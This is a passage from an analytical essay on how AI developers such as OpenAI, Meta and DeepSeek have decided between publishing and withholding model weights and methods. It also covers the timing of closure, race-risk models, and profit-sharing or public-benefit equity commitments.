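Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. This goes beyond the email, which gives recruitment as one reason for sharing but does not rule out others. OpenAI (2024) released the exchange while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in showing that he had agreed. Still, the founders were discussing closure within a month of announcing their openness.

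OpenAI soon made part of this public. On an early version of its website, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI said it "will not keep information private for private benefit", but that it expected eventually to keep some technologies private for safety. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

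In its 2016 tax filing, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison (2026) compared the filings in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that OpenAI had dropped these words by 2018, another change that drew less attention. The argument for closing near the end applies mainly to methods and weights, so it does little to justify this change.

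### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first withheld a model on safety grounds in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, so that people could study each one before the next came out.

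OpenAI knew that others could copy GPT-2. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had publicly released a full-size version. Two other teams, one at Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, had also chosen staged releases. In November OpenAI published the full model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse". In a survey, people had rated its text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version, 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

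Safety is a plausible explanation for the delay, because OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models, though the publicity may have helped the company. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, approved of the gradual release but questioned in *MIT Technology Review* "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was deliberately creating one.

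Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since called the fear about GPT-2 misplaced. In *Our principles*, he nevertheless credits that fear with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing gradually more capable systems so that society can adjust to each (Altman, 2026). The false alarm delayed the full model by nine months. If OpenAI had instead published a dangerous model, it could not have taken the weights back.

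### When safety and profit favour the same choice

In June 2020, OpenAI moved to mediated access with GPT-3, selling use of the model through an API instead of publishing it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused it. The last reason later gained some support. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines.

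OpenAI became much more secretive with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" (quoted on downes.ca). Sutskever said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, in *Fortune*). That competitive motive is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise on its website not to keep information private for private benefit, unless OpenAI's income counts as a public benefit because it pays for the mission.

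Sutskever told *The Verge* that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. Boucher quotes him as saying "Flat out, we were wrong" and predicting that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Yet in 2016 he had described early openness as the right strategy and later closure as the natural next step. Outsiders therefore have his word both that OpenAI was following a plan and that it was correcting a mistake.

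Safety and commercial motives for secrecy are hard to separate, partly because Bostrom's argument gives a safety reason for beating competitors. Keeping methods from a careless rival can preserve a lead, which a developer can use to be careful or to make money. How it uses the lead is therefore better evidence of its motives than the reason it gives for secrecy. OpenAI spent about six months after GPT-4's pretraining making the model safer and easier to use, according to Ryan Lowe, who helped lead its alignment team. That was a substantial delay, but some of the work just made the product better.

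OpenAI never closed completely. It published the weights of its speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022 and returned to releasing open-weight language models with gpt-oss in August 2025, though it kept its flagship models closed. In its 2024 comment to the government, OpenAI listed brand, recruitment and attracting developers as reasons companies publish weights, so its return to openness may have been no more altruistic than its secrecy.

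The same comment describes a rule that could make such decisions less arbitrary. Under the framework OpenAI had at the time, it would not deploy a model with a "High" risk of catastrophic harm unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". People can remove safeguards from open weights, so a strict reading would rule out publishing such a model. A rule that a company announces before seeing the test results is harder to bend for profit, though OpenAI ran the tests itself and could rewrite the rule.

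### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta published the weights of its main Llama models from 2023 to 2025. It earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut anything it sold. After that, its policy became harder to predict. In September 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

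Meta launched Muse Wonder in October and kept it closed. Patience's *Edition 15* (2026) describes it as Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days after the launch, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a different model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta acknowledged that the open model was less capable than Muse Wonder.

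Meta has therefore closed its best model but kept less capable ones open. This keeps many of the benefits of access while withholding the weights that would help rivals most. A company that wanted to charge for its best work would do the same, so the choice is weak evidence of caution. Patience doubts that Meta will earn much from Muse Wonder, because the company has no cloud business or corporate sales force and many buyers will find the free model good enough.

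DeepSeek has both commercial and national motives for openness. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a brief advantage when technology is changing quickly, and that publishing attracts talented people. He also wanted China to contribute to innovation instead of always following others. He said DeepSeek would not become closed.

Liang's reasons are strongest for a company that is behind. Such a company gives up little by publishing a model that is worse than its rivals' products, and it gains users and prestige. If DeepSeek took the lead, its weights would be far more valuable if kept secret. The national motive for openness could reverse too, since a government that welcomes open models while its companies are catching up might prefer secrecy once they are ahead, and DeepSeek could then be forced to break its promise.

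### Choosing the moment

A developer that plans to close has to estimate when the final stage will begin and how long its findings would take to spread if it kept them secret. Suppose rivals would need three years to discover a method, and the developer thinks the final stage is equally likely to be two years away or eight. If it is two years away, the developer should keep the method secret now. If it is eight years away, the developer could keep publishing such methods for another five years, so no single closing date suits both possibilities.

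Followers now seem to need only months to work out much of what a leader has done, so a developer could perhaps wait until quite late to close. But forecasts can be off by more than a few months, as the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining in early 2026 showed.

The other worry was that habits and staff expectations would stop a developer from closing at all. OpenAI's history suggests that these are a weak obstacle. In just over seven years, it went from strongly encouraging publication to disclosing almost nothing about how it had built its best model, and it remained attractive to researchers. Meta has also closed its best model. This also suggests that a general policy of openness is worthless as a long-term promise, since neither company found it very hard to abandon.

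Weights that are already public lock a developer in more firmly. The developer can withhold its next model, but competitors can keep improving the last one it released. Other developers can also still publish, so a single developer that closes can protect only what it knows and others do not. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that without Meta's new model and one from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

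### Starting closed

In a footnote, Bostrom suggested that a developer might do better to start closed. If opening later is easier than closing later, a developer that starts open gives up a valuable option. OpenAI used this option with GPT-2 when it withheld the model, learned more about the danger, and then published it.

A developer may do better to wait even when an immediate release looks worthwhile. Suppose a model's weights would bring benefits worth 10 a year for five years if they are safe, but there is a 10% chance that publishing them would instead cause harm of 300. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300, or 15. If a year of testing would show for certain whether the weights are safe, the developer could give up the first year's benefits and publish only if they are, which is worth 0.9 × 40, or 36. With only a 1% chance of harm, publishing now is worth 46.5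 and waiting 39.6. The case for starting closed therefore depends on how dangerous the model might be and how much the developer would learn by waiting.

Secrecy can also become a habit. A closed company acquires investors who expect profits from exclusive models, and its managers get used to working without outside critics, as Kantrowitz feared. After publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI took almost six years to publish the weights of another language model. A company can technically always open later, but it may stop wanting to. To keep that option, it could set a date for reviewing each decision to withhold a model and let an outsider see the evidence, so that it has to justify continued secrecy.

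### Sharing the benefits without the methods

Sutskever's explanation of OpenAI's name distinguishes a promise to share the science from a promise to share what AI produces. A developer could make the second promise binding while keeping its methods secret. This might reassure rivals and the public without helping anyone build a dangerous system.

Besides cross-holdings, in which developers own shares in one another, Bostrom suggested joint research ventures and pledges to collaborate. A contract to divide the profits would work much like cross-holdings. In the Armstrong model with two teams, μ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 42% if the winner keeps everything. If a contract gives the loser a third of the prize, losing is worth half as much as winning, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk falls to 23%.

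The promise has to be believable. Suppose each team thinks there is only a 50% chance the winner would pay. The winner then keeps five-sixths of the prize on average and the loser gets one-sixth, so enmity is 0.8 and the risk is 35%. Halving the teams' confidence in the promise removes almost two-thirds of its benefit, so whether the contract can be enforced could matter as much as how much it promises.

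OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a bolder promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would end a race when it became most dangerous. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival deserved its help, and it left the terms to later agreements. Altman's 2026 principles do not repeat the promise. They say only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further.

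Some companies have instead set aside shares for the public. OpenAI's restructuring gave investors and employees almost three-quarters of the control that its non-profit had held, according to Fortune (2026), but left the non-profit OpenAI Foundation with an endowment that the company values at about $130 billion. Claims Journal (2026) cautions that this is only an estimate. Anthropic has said it will put an initial 5% of its equity into a Public Benefit Fund. Some investors think Anthropic is worth $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which would make the stake worth $70 billion to $75 billion.

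Divided among everyone alive, the two stakes would be worth about $24 per person. If superintelligence made both companies a thousand times more valuable, each person's share would be roughly $24,000, enough to change most people's lives. But neither company has promised to divide the money this way. Such funds also do little to reduce the pressure to race, since a rival that loses gets nothing from them. Cross-holdings and profit-sharing contracts are better for reducing that pressure, and public funds are better for people who own no share of an AI company.

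Someone outside the company must be able to enforce any of these promises. California's attorney general obtained conditions when OpenAI restructured, including a safety committee on the Foundation's board that may be able to halt a product release. A regulator or court can hold a company to such terms today, but perhaps not once the company controls a superintelligence. Developers who want others to believe them should therefore hand over the shares and veto powers before they know who will win.
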